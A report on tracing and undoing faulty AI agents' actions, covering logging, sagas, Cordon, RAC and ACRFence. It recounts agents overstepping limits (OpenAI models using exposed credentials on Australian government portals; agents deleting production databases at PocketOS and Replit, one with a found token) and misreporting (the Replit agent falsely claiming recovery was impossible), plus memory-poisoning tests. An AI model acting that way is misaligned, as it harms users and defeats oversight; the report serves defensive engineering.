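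Staff can end the branch for a conversation where the agent loaded the note but only answered a question about a kettle's warranty. Other cases are harder. A log can show that the model received the note before it wrote an email, but not whether the email would have been different without it. According to Wang and colleagues, more detailed logging can't settle this, and investigators have to rerun the conversation without the note or track the flow of information while the agent works. The researchers therefore advise firms that need auditable agents to log each step and spend the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on consistent human judgments of whether evidence supported a claim.

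The retailer would replay the run using the recorded tool results, with the real tools disconnected. It would need to do this several times, because results vary between runs. If the promise appears in nine of ten reruns with the note and in none of ten without it, the note is very probably the cause.

The retailer can correct a false promise without this proof of what caused it, but it needs the proof before restarting the agent. The faulty new version made the promise nine times before the note existed, so deleting the note might fix only the old version.

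Staff also have to work out when the note was false. *StateWise* (2026), a paper on repairing agents' stored records, explains that a record can be authentic and still out of date. If the retailer had offered the discount until Monday, the emails sent before then would need no correction.

### Missed customers and needless repairs

A gap in the trail can make the blast radius look smaller or larger than it was. The table shows the effect of removing one link at a time from the invented example.

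| Missing link | What staff would find | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 customers with a false promise | Staff can correct all 65 |
| What the restored version read | The faulty version's 45 emails | Staff miss 20 customers |
| From the note to the nightly summary | 57 customers | Staff miss eight, and the summary continues to mislead the agent |
| Which conversations read the note | 2,000 conversations that took place after the agent wrote it | Staff review 2,000 conversations instead of 100 |

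Reviewing 2,000 conversations at three minutes each takes 100 hours, while reviewing 100 conversations takes five. Searching the outgoing emails for "20%" would be quicker, but it would miss an email that promised "a fifth off" and would pick up emails to customers with genuine vouchers.

If the retailer skipped the review and sent a correction to everyone whose conversation came after the note, it would reach 1,944 people who had received no false promise by email. Even a correction sent only to the 100 people in whose conversations the agent read the note or the summary would reach 44 such people. If one of them had a genuine 20% voucher that the agent had rightly confirmed, the "correction" would withdraw a discount the retailer owed.

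*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) tests a repair method that avoids this kind of mistake. The method follows recorded links from a faulty memory, keeps any conclusion that has independent support and reruns only the steps that need it. In a controlled test, it corrected more answers immediately than a broader repair directed by a language model, and at lower cost. But the fault came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% after the broader repair. The narrower method probably missed some of the faulty memory's effects.

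Repairs to memory can also remove too much. *MemSecBench* (2026) plants malicious memories in agents and tests how well those memories can be cleaned up. Of the successfully poisoned cases, 86.3% passed the first repair check and only 62.5% passed the second, mainly because the clean-up had also damaged harmless memories. A retailer that can't tell which notes came from the faulty version has to choose between leaving some faulty notes in place and deleting good ones.

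### Links that existing systems record

Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found that systems tend to record only the links that matter to their own field. Tests of citation quality, such as ALCE and FActScore, connect a claim in an answer to a supporting document but mostly ignore tools and memory. Security systems such as Agent-Sentry trace where each value in a tool call came from, for example whether an email address came from the user or a web page. These systems often don't record whether the evidence supported what the agent wrote. AgentOps and AgentTrace, which log agents' work, cover every kind of source, but as lists of steps rather than a graph of dependencies.

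Their findings on memory are most relevant to the retailer's false note. Every memory system they reviewed supports recording writes and retrievals at least in part, but none fully handles contradictory memories or checks a memory against evidence. Some security systems do better by monitoring memory from outside. However, the links they compute don't persist beyond the session, and the retailer's note caused damage across sessions.

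A buyer can't easily compare products on this point. None of the 25 benchmark entries in the survey covers the whole chain from evidence to external effects, and none measures whether a trail helps anyone repair the damage. There is also no agreed measure of how complete a trail is, because nobody can count the steps missing from it. Wang and colleagues suggest running tasks whose steps are all known and checking how many of those steps appear in the trail. The retailer could do this during its shutdown drills.

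The survey has limits. It covers works found by following citations from 15 starting papers, and no independent reviewer checked its ratings. It classifies each system by its main purpose, so the results show that few systems combine these functions but don't prove that none does. Of the 71 works, 17 had not been peer reviewed, and these cluster in logging and security, which a firm planning a rollback would rely on most. Commercial products may also record more than research prototypes.

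### Tracing standards

A shared format would let the retailer join records from its agent, payment system and customer database. PROV-DM, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, describes things, the activities that use or produce them, and whoever is responsible. The retailer could use it to record that one conversation generated the false note and another used it. OpenLineage describes how data moves between processing jobs, so it suits the link from the note to the nightly summary.

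OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring software, records each operation as a "span" with a start and an end, and groups related spans into a trace. Its conventions for generative AI have grown quickly. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists successive versions that added tool call details, coverage of the Model Context Protocol and document retrieval, and a required tool name for each tool span.

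These conventions aren't final. Greptime reported in May that they still had the status "Development", and TrueFoundry, another vendor, says they still have it after moving to a separate repository. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also tells existing tools not to switch to newer conventions by default, so two programs at one firm may use different names for the same thing. A firm should store the convention's version with each trace.

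Adopting OpenTelemetry won't complete the trail either. Wang and colleagues regard it as a building block, because it describes the steps of a run but not which evidence supported which claim. The retailer would have to make sure its traces include the customer record that changed, the authority for the change and every later read of a shared note.

### Shared accounts

Even a detailed database log may not show whether the agent made a change. Suppose the retailer's agent, online checkout and address-cleanup script all use one service account, a login meant for software. The log would record every change under that account. Staff looking for the agent's 90 wrong addresses would have to separate them from customers' edits and the script's corrections, and could easily miss some or reverse valid changes.

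Giving the agent its own account solves part of the problem, and a full stop also requires it. The account should change with the agent version, or the gateway should add the version and task number to every call. The log should also record the customer or employee for whom the agent acted. Otherwise, staff can't tell whether the agent exceeded its authority or an employee asked it to make the change. Sub-agents need separate identities for the same reason.

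Outsiders face a similar problem when an agent uses an access key that other people can also use. In 2026, OpenAI found that its models had accessed several Australian government websites during internal training and testing. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), agents used an exposed access key to query one health agency's reporting system. At a crime statistics bureau, a model used a public mapping tool that supplies credentials to visitors' browsers. Neither credential alone would have shown that an AI agent was using it.

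### Twelve weeks from action to notice

The most serious of these cases involved the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. The model was an experimental one being tested, not a firm's working agent, but the case shows how long it can take to discover an action nobody has complained about.

On 18 June, US time, the model was researching medical spending when it gained unauthorised access to the portal. OpenAI had documented the access internally by 12 August, about eight weeks later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and messages. OpenAI emailed Services Australia four weeks later, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. They confirmed the vulnerability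 and took the portal offline on 15 September.

OpenAI found the access only because a separate incident had prompted it to search billions of past runs. It attributed the delay in giving notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

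Partial information is also risky, because the first account may change. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. In a public statement in late September, quoted by IT-Online, it still reported no access to individual patients' records but included credentials among the items the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email alone might have seen no reason to change its passwords. Services Australia checked its own logs to see whether the model's activity went beyond what OpenAI had reported. A firm that sends an early notice should therefore say what it hasn't yet ruled out, and the recipient should compare the notice with its own records.

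Attribution was faster in the incident that prompted OpenAI's search. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, noticed an intrusion itself and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, as Perez recounts. The two cases suggest that a firm shouldn't wait for attribution before blocking harmful activity, and that outsiders may need the operator to identify the agent.

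### Protecting the trail and the people in it

A log is useful to outsiders only if they can trust that nobody has altered it. Wang and colleagues found no reports of tamper-evident records in the logging systems they reviewed. As these systems are described, whoever operates the agent could edit, shorten or reorder the log. That may be acceptable when engineers are debugging their own system, but not when a customer or regulator disputes the firm's account.

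The retailer can make changes to the log detectable by storing a fingerprint with each entry, a short code computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone alters an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. The retailer could still alter an entry and recompute the fingerprints, so it should regularly send the latest one to an outside party, such as its auditor. The agent should have no permission to edit the log. Even a protected log can omit a call or contain a wrong guess about what caused an action.

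Full logs also create a privacy risk. Ninety days of the retailer's logs would cover 90,000 conversations, including names, addresses and complaints. The logs may also contain passwords or access tokens, which an intruder or another agent could use. Wang and colleagues recommend collecting less data, encrypting it, restricting access to it, and limiting how long firms keep it. But deleting entries can remove evidence an investigator needs.

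One compromise is to store the text of conversations separately from the links. The retailer could delete the text after a few months but keep the links, which are the task numbers, agent versions, record numbers and times, for longer and with tighter access controls. The links are still personal data if they lead back to a customer. Staff could use them to find every customer in whose conversation the agent read the false note, although they might no longer be able to see what the agent told those customers.

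The retention period for logs has to allow for late discovery. If OpenAI and Services Australia had deleted their logs after 30 days, OpenAI couldn't have found the June access in August, and the agency couldn't have checked OpenAI's account in September. At the invented retailer, a customer might not try to claim the promised discount until the next order, perhaps six months later.

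## Holding actions back and undoing them in order

Tracing and repairing an agent's effects after a shutdown is slow. Software can spare staff some of this work by controlling the agent's actions while each task is still running, using two methods that come from databases. It can hold actions back until a check passes, or record them and reverse the completed ones when a later step fails.

### Why one transaction can't cover an agent's task

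A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. If a program lowers a stock count and records a sale in one transaction, and the server crashes between the two changes, the database discards the first. The four guarantees of a transaction are called ACID: atomicity (all or nothing), consistency (the data obey the database's rules before and after), isolation (simultaneous transactions don't interfere with each other) and durability (completed changes survive a crash).

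The invented retailer's agent can't process a return in one ordinary transaction, because the payment provider, the email service and the customer database are separate systems with different owners. A protocol called two-phase commit can join separate systems in a single transaction. A coordinator asks each system to prepare its change, and tells them to commit only when all are ready. But every system has to support the protocol and keep its prepared change on hold while it waits for the others. An outside payment provider is unlikely to let a retailer's agent hold changes in its system this way, and nobody can take back a delivered email. The wait could also be long, since a customer may take hours to answer the agent's question. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, note that long transactions can severely slow a system or make one rollback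 set off others.

### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed an alternative for long database tasks that hold up shorter ones. A saga splits the task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. Each step is a transaction of its own that takes effect immediately, and has a compensation, C₁, C₂ and so on, that offsets it. If every step succeeds, the system runs

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

If the step after Tⱼ fails, the system runs

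T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

The failed step needs no compensation because it ran as a transaction and left no changes. Compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Suppose a customer of the invented retailer returns a $60 kettle, and the retailer pays refunds as soon as it has booked a collection.

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Open a return on the order | C₁: close the return |
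| T₂ | Book a courier to collect the kettle | C₂: cancel the booking for a $4 fee |
| T₃ | Refund $60 to the customer's card | None that the retailer can carry out alone |
| T₄ | Email a confirmation | None; retry until the email goes out |

If the payment provider rejects the refund, the software cancels the courier and then closes the return. Closing the return first could leave a courier looking for a return that no longer exists. These steps don't quite restore the original state, because the retailer has lost $4 and the order's history shows that a return was opened and closed.

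The refund, T₃, is the point of no return because once it succeeds, the task can only go forward. If the email then fails, the software should keep retrying or ask an employee to send it, rather than reverse a refund the customer is owed. Steps that may fail but are easy to cancel belong before the point of no return, and steps that will eventually succeed belong after it. If the agent had sent the email first, a rejected refund would have left the customer with a false confirmation.

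A timeout at T₃ is different from a rejection because the money may have gone out. The software should look up the payment before undoing anything. Otherwise, it might cancel the collection of a kettle the retailer has already paid for.

### Holding effects until a check passes

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that treats an agent's whole task as one unit and delays its effects until the end. Cordon sits between the agent and its tools and works in six steps:

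1. It assigns each tool call to the current task.
2. It labels every result and records which later results, changes and messages drew on it.
3. It makes file changes in a private copy, which the agent can read but nobody else can see.
4. It puts outgoing actions, such as messages, in an outbox with their destination, content and required permission.
5. It checks the whole task against the user's request, the agent's authority and the firm's policy.
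6. If the task passes, it copies the changes to the real files and releases the approved actions. Otherwise, it discards the copy and cancels the actions.

Checking the whole task can reveal problems that checking each call separately would miss. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and posts the summary to a chat channel. Each call is routine, and a filter that searches for the key may miss a reworded version. Cordon can still stop the message because it has recorded that the summary came from the log.

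Before committing, Cordon also records which changes and messages it is about to release, in case it crashes. After a restart, it resends a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows they had written, including customer-support and office tasks. An unprotected agent carried out the prohibited action in all 45. Versions of existing defences, such as tool rules and output filters, stopped it in 14 workflows, noticed it too late in five and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped it in all 45, but the rules it enforces also defined what counted as a violation, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The prohibited actions were leaks of secrets, writes to sensitive files and mass deletions, which software can recognise from a rule. They did not include errors that look legitimate, such as a plausible refund to the wrong customer.

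Cordon's effect on task time depended mainly on approvals. When every request was approved, each workflow had one approval, and the average task took 31.4 seconds, compared with 25.6 without Cordon. When risky actions were rejected, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because tasks ended early. Excluding the wait for approval, tasks with Cordon were about a quarter faster than unprotected ones, which implies that each approval took only 12 or 13 seconds. An employee with other work to do would take much longer.

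Cordon didn't noticeably hinder ordinary work. It scored 90% on part of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected agent, and both scored 100% on part of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In rollback tests, the task could continue in all 15 cases after Cordon restored the files, compared with 12 of 15 after Git's reset and clean commands, which don't restore file permissions. Cordon's guarantees cover only the tools it can observe, and it can't take back a message after release.

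A customer conversation is harder to hold back than a file edit. Cordon counts the agent's final answer to the user as an outside effect too, but a customer-service agent has to answer many times before it finishes a task. If the invented retailer holds a refund for checking, the agent has no payment reference to quote and mustn't say the money is on its way. It needs a truthful reply, such as "your refund is awaiting approval".

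Even with no check at the end, a delay gives staff time to find a fault. Suppose the retailer had held every refund for 12 hours. When it stopped the faulty version after 36 hours, about ten of the 30 wrong refunds, worth $600, would still have been in the queue. Customers might not mind the delay, since card refunds often take days to arrive anyway. The same delay would have caught about 18 of the 45 false promises, a larger share than of the refunds, because the agent made 36 of the promises in its last 24 hours, after saving the false policy note. But few customers would wait half a day for an email reply, and a ten-minute hold on emails would probably have caught none of the promises.

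### Recording actions and compensating for them

RAC, by Perera and colleagues, lets an agent act immediately but keeps a record that software can use to reverse its actions. Three of the four authors work at WSO2, a software company. RAC adds an entry to a permanent log before each tool call and completes it with the result. If the call fails, RAC proceeds as follows:

1. If the fault looks temporary, it waits and tries again.
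2. If that fails, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the job.
3. If that also fails, it goes through the log and compensates for the task's completed actions, starting with those that depend on others.
4. It adds an account of the failure and the reversals to the text the agent reads next.

To reverse a flight booking, for example, RAC takes the confirmation number from the booking's result and passes it to the cancellation tool. Without the account in the last step, the agent could act on outdated information, such as by charging a fee for a change that RAC has reversed.

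RAC relies on pairs of tools in which one reverses the other. Developers can specify the pairs in the agent's settings or in the tool's Model Context Protocol definition. Otherwise, a language model looks for a match. If it finds none, RAC treats the tool as having no effects to reverse. Perera and colleagues chose this default because an error for every unmatched tool would interrupt harmless actions, such as printing text. The default is dangerous for the retailer because RAC would treat a refund tool as harmless if it had no matching "recover refund" tool. Waghmare and Sufi's rule is safer because it treats an unclassified tool as irreversible.

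Perera and colleagues compared RAC with an ordinary agent, the same agent with written instructions on recovery, and SagaLLM, an earlier system. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, RAC succeeded in 100% of runs, SagaLLM in 98%, the agent with recovery instructions in 91% and the ordinary agent in 90%. A run also counted as a success if the agent passed the case to a person without leaving side effects. RAC averaged 22 seconds per retail task, compared with 28 for the ordinary agent, but processed about a third more text.

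In telecom, RAC finished 99% of the tasks itself, while the ordinary agent finished 1% and mostly declined the rest. RAC took 58 seconds per task, compared with 16 for the ordinary agent, and used more than three times as much text.

Those tasks warned the agent about possible failures. The researchers also wrote three tasks with unexpected failures: a machine that breaks down temporarily, a machine that breaks down for good, and a flight booking for three people in which the third booking always fails. They ran each task three times with each of two models.

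| Approach | Successes with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successes with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Agent with recovery instructions | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SagaLLM | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| RAC | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

RAC was clearly ahead with the weaker model, but written instructions did just as well with the stronger one. The flight task is the closest to the retailer's failed return, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings after the third fails. RAC managed it in two of three runs with Gemini, but no approach managed it with GPT-5.4. With Gemini, RAC recorded 15 compensations on this task, although a run needs only two. Nine runs per cell are too few to rank the systems, but they show that a recovery log doesn't guarantee a clean recovery.

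### SagaLLM and STRATUS

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, use language models to plan a task as a saga. In their travel example, the system books two flights, two hotels and a train, each paired with a cancellation. If a booking fails, the system cancels the earlier bookings, replans the affected part and asks the user to approve the new plan. Separate agents, each given a short text to read, check for broken constraints that the planner may have forgotten.

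The evaluation of SagaLLM consists of case studies with models from early 2025, without success rates or costs. In one, friends are travelling to a wedding when a traffic alert arrives at 1:00 p.m. DeepSeek R1 replanned by sending a driver to the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived at 12:40. This is a good reason to keep the record of completed actions outside the model. But the case studies concern schedules, so they don't test whether SagaLLM can reverse a real booking or payment.

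Later tests of SagaLLM gave conflicting results. Perera and colleagues found that it improved results on retail tasks but handled unexpected failures badly. In one run without limits, it replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. Kang and colleagues adapted SagaLLM's list of compensations for their own retail tests, and scores fell for five of six models. In the worst case, the average dropped from 0.455 to 0.211. Neither group tested the original program unchanged, and Perera's group had to repair the published code to get it working, so these results may reflect the adaptations more than the design.

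*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents that repair cloud services. It first records the state of the service and gives it a severity score, a weighted sum of alerts, broken service commitments and failed machines. An agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the score is higher afterwards, another program undoes the commands in reverse order; otherwise, the changes stay. In one example, a bad software image raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. STRATUS blocks commands that it can't undo, or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it.

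STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of cloud-repair tasks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Its guarantee never to leave a service worse off assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. A retailer can't assume either, because the researchers concede that exact restoration is difficult in practice, and the retailer's customers and staff edit records all day. The retailer also has no severity score that would rise when its agent pays the wrong person. A bad repair may also harm users while STRATUS is testing it.

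### Duplicate payments after a restart

If the retailer's agent crashes just after paying a refund, the software may restore a checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent's state) from before the payment. The agent then issues the refund again.

Payment systems usually catch repeated requests by requiring a unique reference on each one. If a second request has the same reference, the system returns the first result without paying again. This works for a conventional program, which resends the identical request. A language model writes the request again from scratch and may make up a new reference, in which case the payment system accepts it as a new refund.

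In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten trials in which they restored it to a checkpoint before the transfer, and in none of the ten trials without a restoration. They point out that a dishonest payee who controls one of the agent's tools could cause the crash on purpose, and that each payment would look legitimate by itself. They also found user reports of repeated actions, such as duplicate emails and charges, or related faults in 12 products for building or running agents.

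Restoring an agent can also make a used approval usable again. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, the agent deletes it, and an employee then restores the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent still holds the approval and can use it to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts to reuse an approval succeeded when the approval service checked only that the approval was genuine. When the service kept a list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt.

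ACRFence would keep a log of every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restoration, a language model would compare each new request with the log, ignoring details that normally change, such as reference numbers and times, and looking at those that express intent, such as the amount and recipient. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the request means the same as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded result without repeating the action.
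- If it means something different, ACRFence blocks it, shows the earlier record and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch of the task.
- If it reuses a spent approval, ACRFence warns the agent before it tries.

Zheng and colleagues haven't built or tested ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be manipulated by an attacker. If a customer is owed two $60 refunds for returning two identical kettles, the model might treat the second refund as a repeat. The retailer can avoid much of this uncertainty if its gateway creates the payment reference from the return number and the item. Each kettle then has its own reference, which stays the same however the agent words its request.

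*Resume Means Resume* (2026) sets out formal rules for resuming an agent, measures how well five frameworks follow them and offers a repair for the software that saves and loads checkpoints. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) shows that leaving out any one part of the execution record can change whether a restoration is judged safe. A firm that saves only the conversation therefore can't rely on it to decide which tasks to resume.

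### When compensation fails or never starts

A compensation is itself an action and can fail. The courier may already be on the way when the retailer cancels, or the cancellation service may be down. In RAC's published algorithm, the first failed compensation ends the rollback with an error report, so any actions the rollback hasn't yet reached are not undone. An employee has to receive that report and finish the rollback.

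Customers may also notice the reversal, because each step of a saga takes effect before the next begins. If the kettle refund fails, the customer may already have received the courier's text, packed the kettle and arranged to be at home. Cancelling the courier doesn't undo the time she has lost, and a second text without an explanation may confuse her.

The more serious limit is that compensation needs a signal that something has gone wrong, such as a rejected payment. The payment system accepted all 30 of the retailer's wrong refunds. Every step succeeded, so a saga would have ended normally and RAC would have had no failed call to respond to. Cordon would have released the refunds unless its check compared them with the orders. RAC lets developers write prompts for detecting semantic errors, but the prompt would have to describe the right error, and the model would have to recognise it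 in a refund that looked ordinary.

Once staff have found the wrong refunds by other means, they can still use the log to look up the payment references and amounts they need. But they shouldn't simply start RAC's rollback, because it always reverses a whole task. If a customer received a wrong refund and a correct address change in the same conversation, the rollback would undo the address change but leave the refund in place, because there is no tool to recover it.

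## Repairing business records after wrong writes

After the invented retailer identifies the 90 customers whose addresses the agent got wrong, staff have to correct those addresses in a database that customers and employees are still editing. The staff also need the old addresses, which may exist only in a log or a backup.

An agent can damage records with a destructive write, which removes data such as a table or the contents of a whole disk, or with a plausible wrong write, which replaces a true value with a false one that looks normal. People usually notice a destructive write quickly because programs that need the data stop working. The retailer's wrong addresses were plausible wrong writes. They are real places in the right format, so the database accepts them, couriers deliver to them and no program reports an error.

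The longer a plausible error goes unnoticed, the harder it is to repair. Every backup made after the agent's write contains the wrong address, and firms eventually delete old backups to save space. If the retailer keeps backups for 30 days and a customer notices the mistake after six weeks, no remaining backup contains the right address.

### Ways to recover earlier data

Firms use two standard measures to plan for lost data. The recovery point objective is the longest period of recent changes a firm is willing to lose. The recovery time objective is the longest it is willing to wait for the data to return. Suppose the retailer backs up its database at 2 a.m. each night, and an agent deletes it at 5 p.m. The retailer loses 15 hours of changes. If staff need four hours to load the backup, the database returns at 9 p.m. at the earliest.

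| Method | How it works | Recent data lost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | The firm copies the whole database at intervals | Everything since the last copy | The copy may be old, or stored with the original |
| Point-in-time recovery | The firm keeps a full copy and a log of every later change, and replays the log up to a chosen moment | Often seconds or minutes | It can't go back further than the oldest copy and log |
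| Soft deletion | The system hides deleted data and erases it only after a waiting period | None during that period | It doesn't help with overwritten values |
| Version history | The system saves the old value whenever a field changes | None for the fields it covers | Deleting the database may delete the history too |

Waiting periods for soft deletion vary widely. Railway (2026), a cloud hosting company, keeps deleted storage volumes for 48 hours. Replit, a coding platform, keeps deleted databases for seven days, according to its documentation. ScyllaDB, a database company, used to delete a cluster's nightly backups along with the cluster. It now keeps them for one day by default, and customers can extend this to 60 days. One day is short because an agent could delete a cluster on Friday evening, and the backups would be gone before anyone returned on Monday.

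Many firms keep a second live copy of a database in case a machine fails, but this copy normally repeats every deletion, so it cannot serve as a backup. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion fund, with no AI agent involved. Copies in another region did not protect the fund, but a backup with a different company did.

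A backup also has to work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cites newspaper sources who blamed an agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish competition show. The backup system had failed, so the editors had to cut the season again from raw footage. TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Either way, a test restore might have revealed the faulty backup before the edit was deleted.

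### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one those firms depended on. The company's founder, Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and that it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate area for testing.

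The agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent deleted the production volume in nine seconds with a single request, for which Railway's system required no confirmation.

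Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared too. Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. He restored it, but on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment histories at Stripe, a payment company. Stripe was still billing newer customers whose accounts no longer existed in the restored database. Crane expected that mismatch to take weeks to clean up.

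More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data, but it then did. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April post announcing the recovery. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that PocketOS was running again with all its data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion request had made the backups look unavailable on Railway's dashboard, and that the company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. He doesn't say which copy Railway used.

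Press reports disagree about the outcome. In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Jacobs calls the incident "a full data-loss event", while Techzine reports that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the previous few months of data. Both match what Crane knew on 25 April, but his later post and Railway's account supersede them.

The reports also differ on the cause. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) describes the task as infrastructure optimisation and reports that the agent misread an instruction to clean up unused resources, but Crane's post mentions no such instruction. Business Today adds that the agent bypassed soft deletion. This is only partly right, because Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour waiting period but the API the agent used had none until Railway added one after the incident.

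Crane and Railway still disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full authority, but Abdelwahab points out that customers could already limit one to a single workspace or project. He concedes that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious. As he describes it, a project token is restricted to one project but not to particular actions, so it might still have been able to delete a volume in that project.

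Railway's staff had known about the missing waiting period for at least 11 days. On 13 April, a customer posting as antjanlaban (2026) wrote in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong volume through the same interface, and asked for any surviving copy. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway keeps disaster backups whether or not customers set up their own. The employee may not have known about them, or Railway may not have offered them for ordinary mistakes. A firm should ask its provider beforehand what copies exist, how long they last and who can request them.

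PocketOS got all its data back about three days after the deletion, but by then its customers were working from the old backup. Anything they had entered since Saturday existed only in that copy, so someone had to combine it with the recovered database. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab describes how this was done. A firm that restores an old copy in an emergency should keep a separate record of new entries, in case it later recovers a more complete one.

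### False claims that recovery is impossible

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, during a freeze on changes. The agent told him that it had destroyed every earlier version and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, but his own posts are better evidence of how he did it.

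An agent's account of what can be recovered is as unreliable as its account of what it did. It may have no access to the backup system and no information about copies the provider keeps. Staff should first stop writes to the damaged system so that nothing overwrites the remaining data. They should then check the recovery tools themselves or call the provider.

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who writes as alexeyondata, also called his provider, and AWS support staff helped him restore his data. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes the incident, in which an agent wiped out the platform for his online courses by running a command in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems. Fortune (2026) traces the fault to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which made the live system look safe to delete.

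*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a less complete recovery, based on a developer's Reddit post. Claude Opus 5 ran a command that compares database structures, but it named the live database as the scratch copy, which the tool empties before each comparison. This reset all 22 tables, and two of them disappeared because the outdated instructions for rebuilding the database didn't include them. The developer restored most of the information for the site, a personal project, from backups and other sources, but he had to rebuild parts of the site and re-enter content.

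### Restoring only the wrong values

Restoring the whole database makes sense when an agent has deleted it, but if the agent has only changed some values, a full restoration erases good work too. According to a description quoted in The Stack, Replit's rollback also reverses the user's own edits and any database changes made after the chosen point.

Suppose the retailer's customers and staff make 400 valid changes to customer records a day. If the retailer restored the database to its state just before the faulty version's release 36 hours earlier, it would correct 90 addresses but erase about 600 valid changes. The payment and courier systems would keep their current records, so some customers could exist in one system but not another, as happened at PocketOS. A backup is still useful if staff load it into a separate database and copy only the old addresses.

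For each wrong address, a repair program compares the current value with the one the agent wrote. If they match, the program restores the value from before the agent's write. Otherwise, it sends the record to a person.

| Invented customer | Before the agent | Agent's value | Current value | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 Elm Road | 9 Mill Lane | 9 Mill Lane | Restore 14 Elm Road |
| B | 3 Park Street | 20 High Street | 51 Station Road | Send to a person |
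| C | 8 King Street | 6 Oak Avenue | Flat 2, 6 Oak Avenue | Send to a person |

Customer B may have moved, in which case the current address is right and neither earlier value should replace it. For customer C, an employee may have added a flat number without noticing that the rest of the address was wrong. A program shouldn't erase the latest edit, but that edit isn't necessarily correct either.

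Of the retailer's 90 wrong addresses, 12 have since been edited. The program can restore the other 78, and an employee can handle the 12 in an hour, at five minutes each. The program restores only what nobody has changed since the wrong write. Waghmare and Sufi tested the same rule on whole files, but here it applies to individual fields. If a customer has since changed only her phone number, the program can still restore her address and keep the new number.

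Some fields have to stay together, though. If the program treated street and postcode separately, it could restore the old street beside a new postcode and produce an address that doesn't exist. It should compare and restore the address as a whole.

Someone may have touched the record even if the values match. A customer might really have moved to 9 Mill Lane and confirmed the address that the agent had entered by mistake. The program should also check the change log and send the record to a person if someone other than the agent saved that address last. The figure of 78 automatic repairs is correct only if no such case has occurred.

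They also assume that the old addresses are still right. If a customer asked for 19 Mill Lane and the agent entered 9 Mill Lane, restoring her old address would replace one wrong address with another. Staff need to take the correct address from her request.

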